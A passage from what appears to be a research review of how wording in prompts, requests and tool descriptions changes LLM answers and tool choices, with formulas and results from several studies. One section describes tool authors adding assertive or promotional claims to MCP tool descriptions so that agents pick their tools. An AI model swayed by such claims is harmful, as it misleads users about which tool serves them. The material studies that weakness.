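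These results largely support Hua and colleagues' account of where the variation comes from, but they weaken the conclusion that it is harmless. A person would ignore the code fence around Phi-4's answer, but an agent passes the model's output to a program, and a program that expects bare JSON would reject it. The result for Qwen 2.5 72B is more encouraging, but it was by far the largest of the four models, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

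In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested four families of models on factual questions and on questions about opinions and values, such as items from the World Values Survey. They measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer to a question. They counted two answers as identical if both referred to the same option under different labels, such as "A" in one version and "1" in another. Consistency averaged 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on opinion questions.

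Paraphrasing the instruction changed few answers. Consistency was 0.938 for factual questions and 0.888 for opinions, so about one paraphrase in 16 and one in nine produced something other than the usual answer. Replacing words with near-synonyms affected opinions even less. Changing the layout had a larger effect, with consistency of 0.873 for factual questions and 0.743 for opinions.

Reordering the options appeared to be much worse, at 0.485 and 0.328, but these figures may exaggerate the problem. When an option moves, a model that still chooses it gives a different letter, so researchers must match each letter to its option before comparing answers. Kamal and colleagues describe this step explicitly for substituted labels but less clearly for reordered options.

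Paraphrasing changes answers less than the early studies suggested, but the effect persists even when the scoring is tolerant. It is larger for questions with no factual answer. This may matter for triggers, because whether a task calls for a particular skill is often a matter of judgement. The comparison is only suggestive, since Kamal and colleagues asked about politics and values and did not test actions.

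### Training models to ignore the phrasing

Training a model on many phrasings of each task does less than one might expect to stop its answers from depending on wording. Sadrieh (2026) examines why in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*.

The thesis separates two kinds of sensitivity that an average score mixes together. Suppose that a model answers two questions under two templates. Template A gets the first question right and the second wrong, and template B does the reverse. Both templates score 50%, so a comparison of averages finds no sensitivity at all, even though the template decided every answer. Sadrieh measures this hidden part as

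One measure of how much wording matters compares the best and worst prompt templates. It divides the gap between them on the whole dataset by the average gap between the best and worst template on each question, then subtracts the result from 1.

In the example, the first gap is 0 and the second is 1, so the result is 1, and all of the sensitivity is specific to individual questions. If template A had been right on both questions and template B wrong on both, the result would be 0. Across 11 benchmarks and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an average of 54% of the sensitivity came from particular pairings of template and question, which is consistent with the students' marks in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

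Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch of examples. The gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment. Sadrieh took a model with a billion parameters and computed a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same examples. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings had gradients in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which cancelled about a fifth of their combined size.

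Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method replaces the plain average. It first discards the smallest 20% of the adjustments for each phrasing. Then, for each parameter, it checks whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total, and averages only the larger group. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

On the two smallest models, these methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on several phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variance. Sadrieh recommends the new methods only where training adjusts all of a model's parameters. The two 8-billion-parameter models, which were trained with a technique that takes less computation and adjusts only a small set of added parameters, did not show the same clear benefit. It is unknown whether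 the methods would help a frontier model.

Hua and colleagues argue that likelihood scoring exaggerates sensitivity to wording, while Sadrieh argues that it can hide this sensitivity. An answer counts as correct as long as the correct option remains slightly more probable than the others, even if the text that the model would write changes completely. They can both be right, since the method ignores the written answer and can err in either direction. Sadrieh's main measure scores an output by the words it shares, in order, with the reference answer, so it penalises correct answers that are worded differently. The size of the improvement would be more certain if a judge had confirmed it.

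### Does the objection apply to actions?

Much of Hua and colleagues' objection does not apply to tool calls. A researcher who checks the execution trace can see what the model did and doesn't have to infer its choice from probabilities. A lenient judge can accept "fifty years" in place of "50 years", but a sentence promising to check the weather is not a weather lookup, however leniently it is judged. An unparseable call is also a real failure, because the harness can't execute it.

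Rigid matching can still mislead when an agent can perform an action in several ways. For example, an agent can open a file with a dedicated reading tool or print it with a shell command. If a test accepts only the reading tool, using the shell command would count as a missed trigger, and a change of wording that led the agent to switch to the shell command would appear to reduce reliability. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by counting any tool call that returns the contents of a skill's file as an invocation of that skill.

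An agent can also reach the goal without making the expected call, much as a model can give a correct answer in unexpected words. If an agent does the header task well without the header skill, a study that reported only trigger rates could record a large effect of wording even though the quality of the work had not changed. Researchers therefore need to measure the outcome as well as the call before they describe this sensitivity as harmful. Where the call is itself a requirement, as with the car assistant's weather check, a missed call is a failure whatever the outcome.

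The offsetting gains and losses in question answering are another reason to be cautious about averages. Two versions of a skill's description could each trigger the skill on 90% of test requests but fail on different ones. If one version replaced the other, a user whose usual request stopped working would notice, even though the average stayed the same.

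## Does rewording a request change whether the model calls a tool?

Rewording a request can change whether a model calls a tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that tools widened the wording spread between many pairs of models. On some kinds of task, the main reason was that the wording changed whether a model called the tool. Before running the experiments, they had predicted that tools would halve the spread for every pair. Tools might seem likely to make a model less sensitive to wording, because a tool returns the same result however the user phrased the question.

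One of their questions asks for the number of heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) in the molecule `C=CC1=C(C=CC(=C1)Br)Br` and offers four options. A careful reader can count eight carbons and two bromines from the notation, and the model also has a tool that counts them. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, called the tool under four of the five wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it started counting atoms in prose and reached its token limit without calling the tool. The software then added an answer line, where the model gave the wrong letter. When the prompt already contained the tool's output, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

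### Separating the call from the tool's answer

Six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters answered about 2,200 questions in five domains. A tool could directly answer every type of question about molecules and graphs (networks of nodes and links), and some types about music. For financial tables and mathematics, the tools returned values that the model still had to combine. A description of the tools always came first, but none of the five wordings in each domain mentioned them. In the main set-up, a model called a tool by writing a line such as `CALL heavy_atom_count()`, up to six times per question.

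Giving a model tools adds information, a longer prompt, a syntax to follow and a decision about whether to call. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separated these effects with control conditions. In one, the prompt contained the tool's report from the start, so the model didn't have to decide whether to call. In another, the model could call tools as usual, but they always returned "no information".

With the report supplied, all six models answered 98% to 100% of the molecule questions correctly. When they had to call the tool themselves, accuracy ranged from 75% for Phi-4 to 100% for Qwen3 30B. The median wording spread between two models was 17 percentage points with tools and 2 with the report supplied. With empty tools, accuracy was close to what the models achieved by answering immediately, so the gain from tools came from the reports.

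Scores near 100% leave little room for variation, but two further results suggest that this did not exaggerate the stabilising effect of supplying the report. In music, accuracy with the report supplied was only about 60%, and wording still had no more effect than when the models answered without tools. For molecules and graphs, the researchers replaced about a quarter of the supplied reports with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by up to 26 points, but none of the 105 comparisons between models became more sensitive to wording than without tools. The instability therefore depended on the model having to obtain the report itself.

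### From missed calls to wrong answers

A short formula connects call frequency to accuracy. Let *c* be the call frequency under a given wording, *a*₁ the model's accuracy in episodes (attempts at a question) with at least one call, and *a*₀ its accuracy in episodes without one. Then

accuracy = *a*₀ + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it calls a tool and 45% of the time when it doesn't. If one wording leads it to call the tool in 95% of episodes, its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.53, or 95%. If another wording lowers the call frequency to 52%, its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.52 × 0.53, or 73%. Accuracy falls only because the model calls the tool less often, since the tool is as good as before and the model uses its output just as well.

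The results for molecules were close to the example. When models called a tool, they were right in at least 97% of episodes under every wording, but Qwen3 8B's call frequency varied by 43 points across wordings, as in the example.

In practice *a*₁ and *a*₀ can also change with the wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore compare each wording with values pooled over all five, which a bar marks here, and calculate how much of the change in accuracy comes from calling more or less often:

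call-frequency component = ½(*c* − *c̄*)[(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*ā*₁ − *ā*₀)].

The formula multiplies the change in call frequency by the accuracy advantage of episodes with a call over those without. That advantage is the average of its value for this wording and its value across all five. The rest of the change in accuracy comes from the model doing better or worse among episodes with a call or among those without. Call frequency accounted for 94% of the variation in the gap between two models for molecules, 75% for graphs and 57% for music, but only 6% for tables and 7% for mathematics. In those two domains, accuracy depended much more on which tool a model chose, what arguments it passed and what it did with the result.

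This calculation doesn't prove that the missing calls caused the errors, because a model might skip the tool mainly on questions it would have got wrong anyway. That is unlikely for molecules, since the models could answer nearly all the same questions in the supplied-report condition. The results for individual questions are consistent with this. For the four models whose calling varied most, answers switched between right and wrong on 58% to 63% of the molecule questions where the wording changed the decision to call, and on at most 28% of those where it didn't.

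A model's call frequency can also stay steady across wordings while its decisions on individual questions change. Mistral Small 24B's call frequency on graphs varied by only 6 points across the wordings, but on 38% of the questions it called a tool under some wordings and not others. The gains and losses offset each other, as they did for plain answers.

Wording affected some models far more than others, so it could change which one looked better. For molecules, in 4 of the 15 pairs of models, each model beat the other by more than 5 points under at least one wording. This didn't happen in any pair without tools. The practical effect was small, since choosing the best model under one wording and using it under the others lost an average of 3 points of accuracy in music and less than 1 elsewhere.

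### Which changes made the calls reliable

The researchers then varied the set-up for the molecule questions to see what would make the models call tools consistently. The table gives the range of each model's call frequency across the five wordings, in percentage points, with its average call frequency in parentheses. The researchers compared three pairs of models on four ways of writing the molecule, and the last column counts how many of these twelve comparisons showed that tools increased the spread across wordings relative to answering immediately.

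| Change to the set-up | Qwen3 8B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Wider comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 (84%) | 27 (50%) | 22 (89%) | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the token allowance | 41 (85%) | 25 (53%) | not tested | 4 of 4 |
| Half of the tool's reports wrong | 42 (84%) | 25 (49%) | 23 (89%) | 0 of 12 |
| Same closing sentence in every wording | 35 (83%) | 21 (68%) | 8 (95%) | 7 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 34 (88%) | 30 (64%) | 11 (98%) | 9 of 12 |
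| First answer without a call refused | 1 (99%) | 14 (77%) | 21 (91%) | 1 of 12 |
| Second tool description | 7 (97%) | 6 (94%) | 0 (100%) | 0 of 12 |

The larger token allowance made little difference. Qwen3 8B ran out of tokens in the heavy-atom example, but that doesn't explain most of its missed calls.

Making half of the reports wrong made the comparisons stable but did not make the calls more consistent. A call now led to a right answer only about half the time, little better than answering without one, so missing a call barely lowered accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy could conclude that the trigger was reliable when it was as erratic as before.

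Rejecting a first answer that came without a tool call worked very well for Qwen3 8B, but Llama 3.1 8B often repeated its answer and still made no call. One rewrite of the tool description worked for all three models, but another didn't fully work for any of them. Moving the description into the system message made Qwen3 8B call a tool in every molecule episode, but widened Llama 3.1 8B's range from 22 points to 52.

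These ranges probably understate the variation that real users would produce. When the researchers added five more wordings for three of the models, the range of the difference between two models on molecule questions widened by a median factor of 2.9 with tools and 1.1 without them. Chance variation between runs was much smaller. Repeating the full set of molecule questions for Qwen3 8B moved no comparison by more than about 1 point.

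### Asking for only a letter

Each wording of the molecule, graph and music questions ended with an instruction on how to answer, such as "Answer with the letter of the correct option only", "Reply with a single letter" or "Respond with only the option letter". People would treat these as the same instruction.

Qwen 2.5 72B, which the researchers tested in addition to the original six models, called a tool in at most 3% of episodes under the third version and in 61% to 100% under the other four wordings. When the researchers gave every wording the same closing sentence, it called a tool every time. The low rate may be because a model that takes "only the option letter" literally can't write a call first. But the first version has the same literal meaning, and the model still called a tool in at least 61% of episodes under it.

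The clause also accounted for most of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on graphs, where removing it reduced the range of call frequency from 69 points to 9. It accounted for little of Phi-4's or Qwen3 8B's behaviour. On graphs, Qwen3 8B's range rose from 10 points to 21 without the clause.

No wording was bad for every model. For each of the six models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ranked the five wordings by how often the model called a tool. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when there is no overall agreement. W was at most 0.13 in any domain. Six random rankings would average about 0.17, so the models showed no sign of agreement. The bare-letter wording lowered calls the most on average, but some models almost stopped calling tools under it while others hardly changed.

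Larger models were not always less sensitive to wording. In the Qwen3 family, models with 14 billion parameters or more called a tool under almost every wording, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models varied. Qwen 2.5 72B, which is larger but from an earlier generation, varied the most of all in how often it called a tool.

### What a native tool interface changes

Most commercial agents use the model's native interface, the structured format for tool calls that its developer trained it to produce, instead of asking it to write `CALL` on a line of text. The researchers tested native calls with three models. The table shows the range of call frequency across wordings, in percentage points, first for the plain-text set-up and then for native calls.

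| Domain | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 43 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 26 → 0 |
| Graphs | 10 → 1 | 69 → 1 | 6 → 7 |
| Music | 34 → 10 | 48 → 1 | 24 → 23 |
| Tables | 36 → 1 | 45 → 0 | 29 → 63 |
| Mathematics | 9 → 60 | 6 → 0 | 10 → 12 |

With native calls, the instability disappeared for molecules, and all three models called a tool in every episode. This is strong evidence that much of the instability came from the improvised plain-text format. But wording still affected native calls in other tasks. Mistral Small 24B used a tool in 28% of table episodes under one wording and 90% under another, and Qwen3 8B ranged from 24% to 84% in mathematics. Both had been steadier with the plain-text format.

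A missed call matters most when the model can't answer the question without the tool. In those two domains, more calls would not necessarily have helped, because most models did worse with the plain-text tools than when they reasoned without them. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on tables fell from 55% to 22%, and in 61% of episodes it kept calling tools until it reached the limit of six calls. The native interface reduced that share to 8%.

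The study covers open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, all well behind the frontier. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token. This probably didn't cause the effect, since Qwen3 8B's range for molecules was 40 points with random sampling and 43 with greedy decoding. Reasoning could matter more, since Qwen3 8B called a tool in 84% of molecule episodes with its thinking mode off but only 12% with it on, when it can reason at length before responding. The study doesn't test whether newer reasoning models do the same.

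### Paraphrases that still ask for the same thing

Two other studies reworded requests in a more ordinary way and found little sign that models stopped calling tools. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) had a language model paraphrase 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They gave both versions to nine models and checked whether each call matched the expected one. With the reworded requests, the share of matches fell by 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by up to 19% for the others.

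Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attributed most of this drop to the scoring method. One request asked about humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the paraphrase changed this to "Miami,FL". The models called the right weather tool and gave the location as "Miami, FL". The benchmark accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", but not "Miami, FL", so it marked the call wrong. Mismatched argument values like this one made up 70% to 90% of errors.

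Llama 3.1 70B failed on 3.5% of the original requests and 17.5% of the paraphrases. If 70% to 90% of the failures on paraphrases were mismatched values, other errors affected only about 2% to 5% of the paraphrased requests, which is close to the model's total failure rate on the originals. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor proposed a more tolerant scoring method but did not run it, so it remains possible that some of the mismatched values were real mistakes.

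They also tested the original requests with related tools added, which roughly doubled the number available. Accuracy fell by only 1% to 8%, but here the errors were real mistakes. One model, asked for Manchester United's position in the league, requested the whole league table.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance. Paraphrasing the request was among the mildest. It lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average across the models, compared with nearly 8 for typing errors, roughly 30 for errors returned by the tools and roughly 40 for misleading information about the tools. The largest drop from paraphrasing was 8.5 points, for OpenAI's o4-mini. With so few tasks, the margin of error for one model was about 9 points, so even that drop could be due to chance.

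The paraphrases also changed the requests very little. The instructions for writing them prohibited any change to names, places, numbers or dates, which avoided the problem with "Miami, FL". Some of the requests were whole conversations, and in one the paraphrase changed only the sentence that gave a username and password. A language model checked 50 of the paraphrases and gave them all full marks for preserving the meaning. The small drop is therefore good evidence that models tolerate synonyms in an explicit request, but it is little evidence of how they handle requests phrased in an entirely different way.

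### Hints and formal requests

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, used a language model to rewrite requests to email assistants in several styles, including indirect, formal, casual, long-winded and emotional. They also checked whether each rewritten request still asked for the same thing. An indirect request states a need or drops a hint instead of giving an instruction. For example, "send Ana the report" might become "Ana still doesn't have the report".

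The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on two sets of tasks, ToolTalk and WorkBench. ToolTalk has 50 conversations, each with about four user messages, and an agent succeeds only if it makes every required call and takes no wrong action. WorkBench has 90 email tasks and checks the state of the mailbox and other data afterwards. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points.

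| Style of request | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Emotional | −8.7 | −8.5 |
| Long-winded | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Casual | −4.0 | −0.4 |

The drops for indirect and formal requests were statistically significant on both benchmarks. The emotional style had a significant effect only on WorkBench, and the last two styles had no significant effect on either. When the same model only had to answer questions about emails, its score fell much less, by 3.2 points for indirect questions and 1.0 for formal ones. The scores measure different things, so the drops aren't directly comparable, but formality had a clear effect only when the model had to act.

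The agents mostly failed by making too few tool calls. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that they made fell by 11 points for indirect requests and 10 for formal ones, while the rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. The success rate fell further, because one missing call fails a whole conversation. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks with no tool call at all from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase almost exactly equal to the fall in accuracy. It also reduced unwanted changes to the data from 8.9% of tasks to 4.8%, because an agent that calls no tools can't change the data.

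Indirect requests on WorkBench had a different effect. The agent nearly always called a tool, but its calls matched the expected ones less closely. This mismatch is weak evidence about the cause, because different calls can evidently lead to the same correct result. Casual wording reduced the match even more but barely changed accuracy.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the main verb matters. In a direct request, the main verb usually names the action, while an indirect request often omits that verb and a formal one tends to put it in a subordinate clause. Their counts only partly support this. On WorkBench, long-winded rewrites kept the original main verb in place slightly less often than formal ones (14.4% against 15.5%), but had no significant effect on accuracy.

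The formal rewrites may also have changed more than the tone. The published prompt for producing them describes the input as a question about an email and suggests openings such as "Could you please confirm" and "I wanted to check". If Chen and colleagues used the same prompt for instructions to act, some of the rewrites may have read like requests for information, which a model could reasonably answer without calling a tool. The indirect results on WorkBench have a similar weakness. They count all 90 tasks, although 26 of the rewrites failed at least one check, often because the hint no longer identified the email or other record to change.

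ToolTalk provides better evidence on indirect requests, since most of the rewrites passed and all three models that Chen and colleagues tested did significantly worse on them, by 14 to 22 points. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest success rate on the original requests and the largest drop. The comparison was still noisy, since shortening the requests without otherwise changing their style lowered Terra's success rate by 9 points.

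### How the results fit together

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define prompt robustness as accuracy on reworded prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio allows a rough comparison between the studies. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested average about 0.97, and Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.85 in Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's test. GPT-5.6 Terra scores 0.87 on WorkBench with formal requests and 0.57 on ToolTalk with indirect ones.

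The middle two figures are nearly equal but have different explanations. Llama 3.1 70B usually made the right call but lost marks for how it wrote an argument, while GPT-5.6 Terra often made no call. A developer could fix the first problem by changing the scoring to accept "Miami, FL" as a location, but changing the scoring would not help when the agent never sent an email. The ratio should therefore be reported with how often the model called a tool.

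Wording affected tool calling most when the model had another way to respond, which mostly explains why the studies' results differ. In the tests by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor and by Zhou and colleagues, the expected response was a tool call, and the paraphrase still asked plainly for something that one of the tools did, so the model had little reason to respond differently. By contrast, Qwen3 8B could try to count the atoms itself, and an email assistant could reply to a hint with a sentence.

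The kind of rewording also mattered. Replacing "search for" with "look for" changes neither the requested action nor the permitted form of the answer. With a hint, the model has to infer the action, and "respond with only the option letter" appears to rule out writing a call. The effect of whether the molecule or the question comes first is harder to explain this way, so explicitness can't be the only factor.

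On this account, the web server's owner would risk little by replacing "make it read the headers" with "have it parse the headers". Saying only that the server discards the headers would be riskier, because the agent might explain the problem instead of fixing it. Deciding whether to open the header skill resembles Qwen3 8B deciding whether to count the atoms itself, but none of these studies tested skills.

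## Does rewriting a tool's description change which tool is chosen?

The wording of a tool's description, like the wording of a request, can affect whether a model calls a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of graph episodes, depending on which of three descriptions it read. Tools that do the same job are common because anyone can publish a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When a model has several such tools to choose from, rewriting one tool's description can greatly change how often the model chooses it, although the tool's parameter names and its position among the alternatives can matter even more.

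### Advertising the same tool

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, took questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard that each came with one suitable tool. They gave models a choice between that tool and a copy that differed only in its description. They asked each question twice, once with the edited copy listed first and once with it second, so that order could not explain the result. The edits included assertive wording, claims of active maintenance, usage examples, names of well-known companies, numbers, changes in length or tone, and text in other languages.

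Assertive wording had the largest effect of any single edit, leading GPT-4.1 to use the edited tool up to seven times as often as the original. Saying that the tool was maintained or mentioning company names also increased its use. Combining several edits led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use the edited tool more than ten times as often. If a model makes one call per question, a ratio of ten to one means it picks the edited tool about 91% of the time, even though the edits don't change what the tool does.

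Both models are now old. Faghih and colleagues also compared the most effective edits on 17 models and found that larger models and reasoning models were still susceptible, but all 17 date from 2025 or earlier.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found a similar effect in two newer models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. Each trial offered two tools and required the model to call one. Wang added praise to one description and used neutral filler to keep the lengths similar. The four kinds of praise were superlatives such as "world-class", claims of popularity, expert endorsements and promises of good results. Using all four together raised the tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, worked about as well as adding one superlative. Wang treats these results as provisional until blind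 ratings of the phrases are complete.

Models differ in how strongly they respond to sales-heavy descriptions. In an earlier exploratory experiment by Wang, DeepSeek-V3 chose the tool with such a description 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 68% of the time, where 50% would show no preference. The sales-heavy descriptions were also longer and contained words that hinted at better performance, so praise may not explain all of the preference.

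The effect of praise is harder to detect among real tools. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had seven models choose among groups of five interchangeable online services, with ten groups and 100 requests for each. For the three models whose correlations the paper lists, the number of promotional words in a service's description had no significant correlation with how often the model chose it. The best predictor was how close the description was in meaning to the request. With only 50 services, which differed in many ways at once, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of praise. A controlled experiment gives better evidence of what a particular edit does.

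Tool authors can exploit this sensitivity to attract calls that their tools would not otherwise receive, but improving the quality of a description can also attract calls. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers, the programs that provide tools through the protocol. They found 3,449 that explained parameters incorrectly and 3,093 that didn't describe what the tool returns. When servers with equivalent functions competed, one whose description met their quality standard received 72% of the choices, compared with 20% under an even split. Its share was roughly ten times the average rival's, about the same advantage that Faghih and colleagues produced by adding unsupported claims. A model that sees only the descriptions has little means of distinguishing accurate ones from exaggerated ones.

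### Changing one field at a time

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) compares the effect of a tool's description with those of its name, parameter schema and the name of its server.

Records of 367,174 tools from five public registries contained 169 tools named `send_email` after duplicates were removed. These tools had 78 different sets of parameters, and the most common set (`to`, `subject`, `body`, `cc` and `bcc`) accounted for only about 15% of them. About two thirds had only a brief description. A model with several of these tools available would therefore see the same name and similar descriptions, but different parameters.

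Real tools usually differ in several fields at once, so a survey can't show which difference matters. Li and colleagues wrote their own versions of tools, changing only one field in each comparison. The tools covered five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, and creating an issue (a problem report) or a pull request (a proposed code change) on the code-sharing site GitHub. For names and schemas, they compared a common form with a less common one from the survey. For descriptions, they compared a brief statement of what the tool does with a fuller version that also explained its parameters and sometimes its results.

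Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026, with thinking modes off or at a minimum. They gave each model one of a task's 50 requests along with two, three or five candidate tools, and recorded which tool it called without executing the call. They rotated the list so that every tool appeared in every position equally often.

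To separate the effect of a field from that of position, they used a conditional logit model, a standard statistical method for analysing choices among several options. It gives each tool a score and makes the chance of choosing the tool proportional to the exponential of that score. The probability of choosing the tool in position *i* is

P(*i*) = exp(*βx*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*βx*ⱼ + *γ*ⱼ),

where the sum in the denominator covers all the candidates. The value of *x*ᵢ is 1 if the tool has the common name or schema, or the fuller description, and 0 if it has the alternative. The coefficient *β* measures how much that version adds to a tool's score. The coefficient *γ*ᵢ measures the advantage of being in position *i* instead of last. Fields that are identical in all the candidates add the same amount to every score, so they cancel out.

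Suppose there are three tools, only one has the favoured version, and position has no effect. That tool has a score of *β* and the others have a score of 0. Since exp(0) is 1, the probability of choosing the favoured tool is

exp(*β*) / (exp(*β*) + 2).

If *β* is 0, the probability is 1/3, or 0.33, which is chance. Li and colleagues report a median coefficient size of 1.48 for server names, which gives a probability of 4.39/6.39, or 0.69. For parameter schemas, the median size is 3.82, which gives 45.6/47.6, or 0.96.

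The table gives their results for three candidates. An estimate counts as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Each median is taken over the absolute values of the clear estimates only. The medians for tool names and descriptions were calculated from the published coefficients. The last column applies the formula above to each median.

| Field | Clear estimates | Median size | Chance of choosing one favoured tool among three |
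|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 1.48 | 0.69 |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 1.72 | 0.74 |
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 3.82 | 0.96 |

Leaving out the unclear estimates makes tool names look more influential than they were, because changing the name usually had no detectable effect. It probably also understates the effect of schemas. Four of the five omitted schema estimates were very large but imprecise, because the model chose the same version almost every time. In two further cases, a model chose the same version every time, so the method could not produce a finite estimate.

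All 21 clear estimates for descriptions favoured the fuller version, but its advantage seems to depend on most of the competing tools lacking one. In the email task, Gemini strongly favoured the fuller description when only one of three tools had it (coefficient 3.50). When two of the three had it, Gemini favoured the tool with the brief description (−1.83). GPT and DeepSeek also favoured the fuller description when most candidates lacked it, but had no clear preference when most had it. A developer who tests a new description against poorly documented tools could therefore see an improvement that disappears once the other tools have fuller descriptions too.

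Between two tools, a coefficient of 1.72 means odds of about 5.6 to 1, so explaining the parameters had a smaller typical effect than Faghih and colleagues' combined edits, whose effect exceeded 10 to 1. The models were different, and Faghih and colleagues wrote their edits to attract calls, so this rough comparison does not show that praise generally works better than explanation.

### Why parameter schemas mattered so much

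Li and colleagues found that a tool's parameter schema affected whether models chose it. In two-tool comparisons on the email task, renaming the parameter `to` as `recipient_id` reduced a tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming it as `receiver` left the share between 35% and 51%.

Word matching alone doesn't explain either result, because "receiver" never appeared in the requests. A more likely explanation is that `recipient_id` suggests an account number or another identifier, while the user has supplied an email address. When the researchers gave the matching fields of both tools the same written description, the penalty largely disappeared, and the models chose the tool with `to` 50% to 60% of the time instead of 90% to 99%.

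On this reading, the model couldn't see the code and made a sensible guess in avoiding `recipient_id`. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends calling a parameter `user_id` instead of `user` to avoid ambiguity. That advice is consistent with the result, because `user_id` is clearer when the tool needs an identifier, but a name ending in `_id` is misleading when the tool needs an email address.

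The models also tended to choose tools that listed their inputs separately. One version of a tool for creating an issue had separate fields for the owner, repository, title and body. The other had a single field, `params_dict`, which accepted any contents and had no description of what to include. With three candidates, every model chose a tool with separate fields in at least 93% of trials, even when only one of the three had them.

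In the pull request task, this preference depended on how the request named the repository. One version of the tool had separate fields for the owner and the repository, and the other had one combined field. Li and colleagues wrote each request in two forms, one naming the owner and repository separately and the other joining them in a path such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`. Every model's preference for separate fields was weaker when the request contained a path. GPT's coefficient fell from 3.82 to 1.95, while Qwen's fell from 6.05 to −1.01, so Qwen favoured the combined field. The models seem to have favoured the tool whose inputs most resembled what the user had supplied.

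Blankenstein and colleagues replaced different parts of the services' metadata with random text and measured how far the distribution of choices moved. Changing a service's description had a large effect and changing its parameters had the smallest, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues' result for parameters. However, Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled only the parameters' written descriptions and left intact the names and structure, which Li and colleagues changed. They also used older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two results are compatible if models rely mostly on a parameter's name and use its description mainly when the name is unclear.

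The ranking in the table depends on which edits Li and colleagues chose. Replacing four labelled fields with an unexplained dictionary removes information the model needs, whereas both versions of the description stated the tool's purpose correctly. A vague or false description might have had a larger effect than any of their schemas. Their results show that a developer who rewrites only the description may leave a larger problem unfixed, but they do not support neglecting descriptions.

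When Li and colleagues let all four fields differ at once in the email task, parameter names still had the largest coefficient for four of the five models. For Qwen, the coefficient for descriptions was slightly larger. Tool names again had little effect. In its own tests, Anthropic found that putting a service's name at the start or end of its tools' names had noticeable effects, which varied by model.

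Some of a model's preferences among tools depend little on how the tools are currently described. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification service. The model's use of that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, which is still below the 20% expected if it chose evenly among the five services. In their other tests, models still favoured particular services after the researchers scrambled the names, descriptions and parameter descriptions together. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services reversed their shares in one group of services and barely changed them in another. A developer therefore can't assume that copying a popular rival's description will make their own tool as popular.

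### Position in the list

In Li and colleagues' order task, when two tools differed only in server name or tool name, all five models called the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials. Claude also called the first tool every time when only the description differed. Qwen did so whichever field differed, including the schema.

Stronger preferences could outweigh a tool's position in the list. With the same two-tool list, GPT chose the tool with separate parameters in 97% of trials, and the first-listed tool in only 51%. Suppose, in the conditional logit formula, that the favoured tool is last of three and that the first position adds 3 to a tool's score, while the second adds nothing. A preference coefficient of 1.48 then gives the favoured tool a probability of 0.17, half of what it would have by chance, but a coefficient of 3.82 gives it 0.68. A developer could therefore improve a description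 and see no change in calls because another tool comes first in the list.

Blankenstein and colleagues measured the same tendency as a distance from an even split. If a model chooses the tool in position *i* with probability P(*i*), and there are *K* tools, the distance is

δ = ½ Σᵢ |P(*i*) − 1/*K*|.

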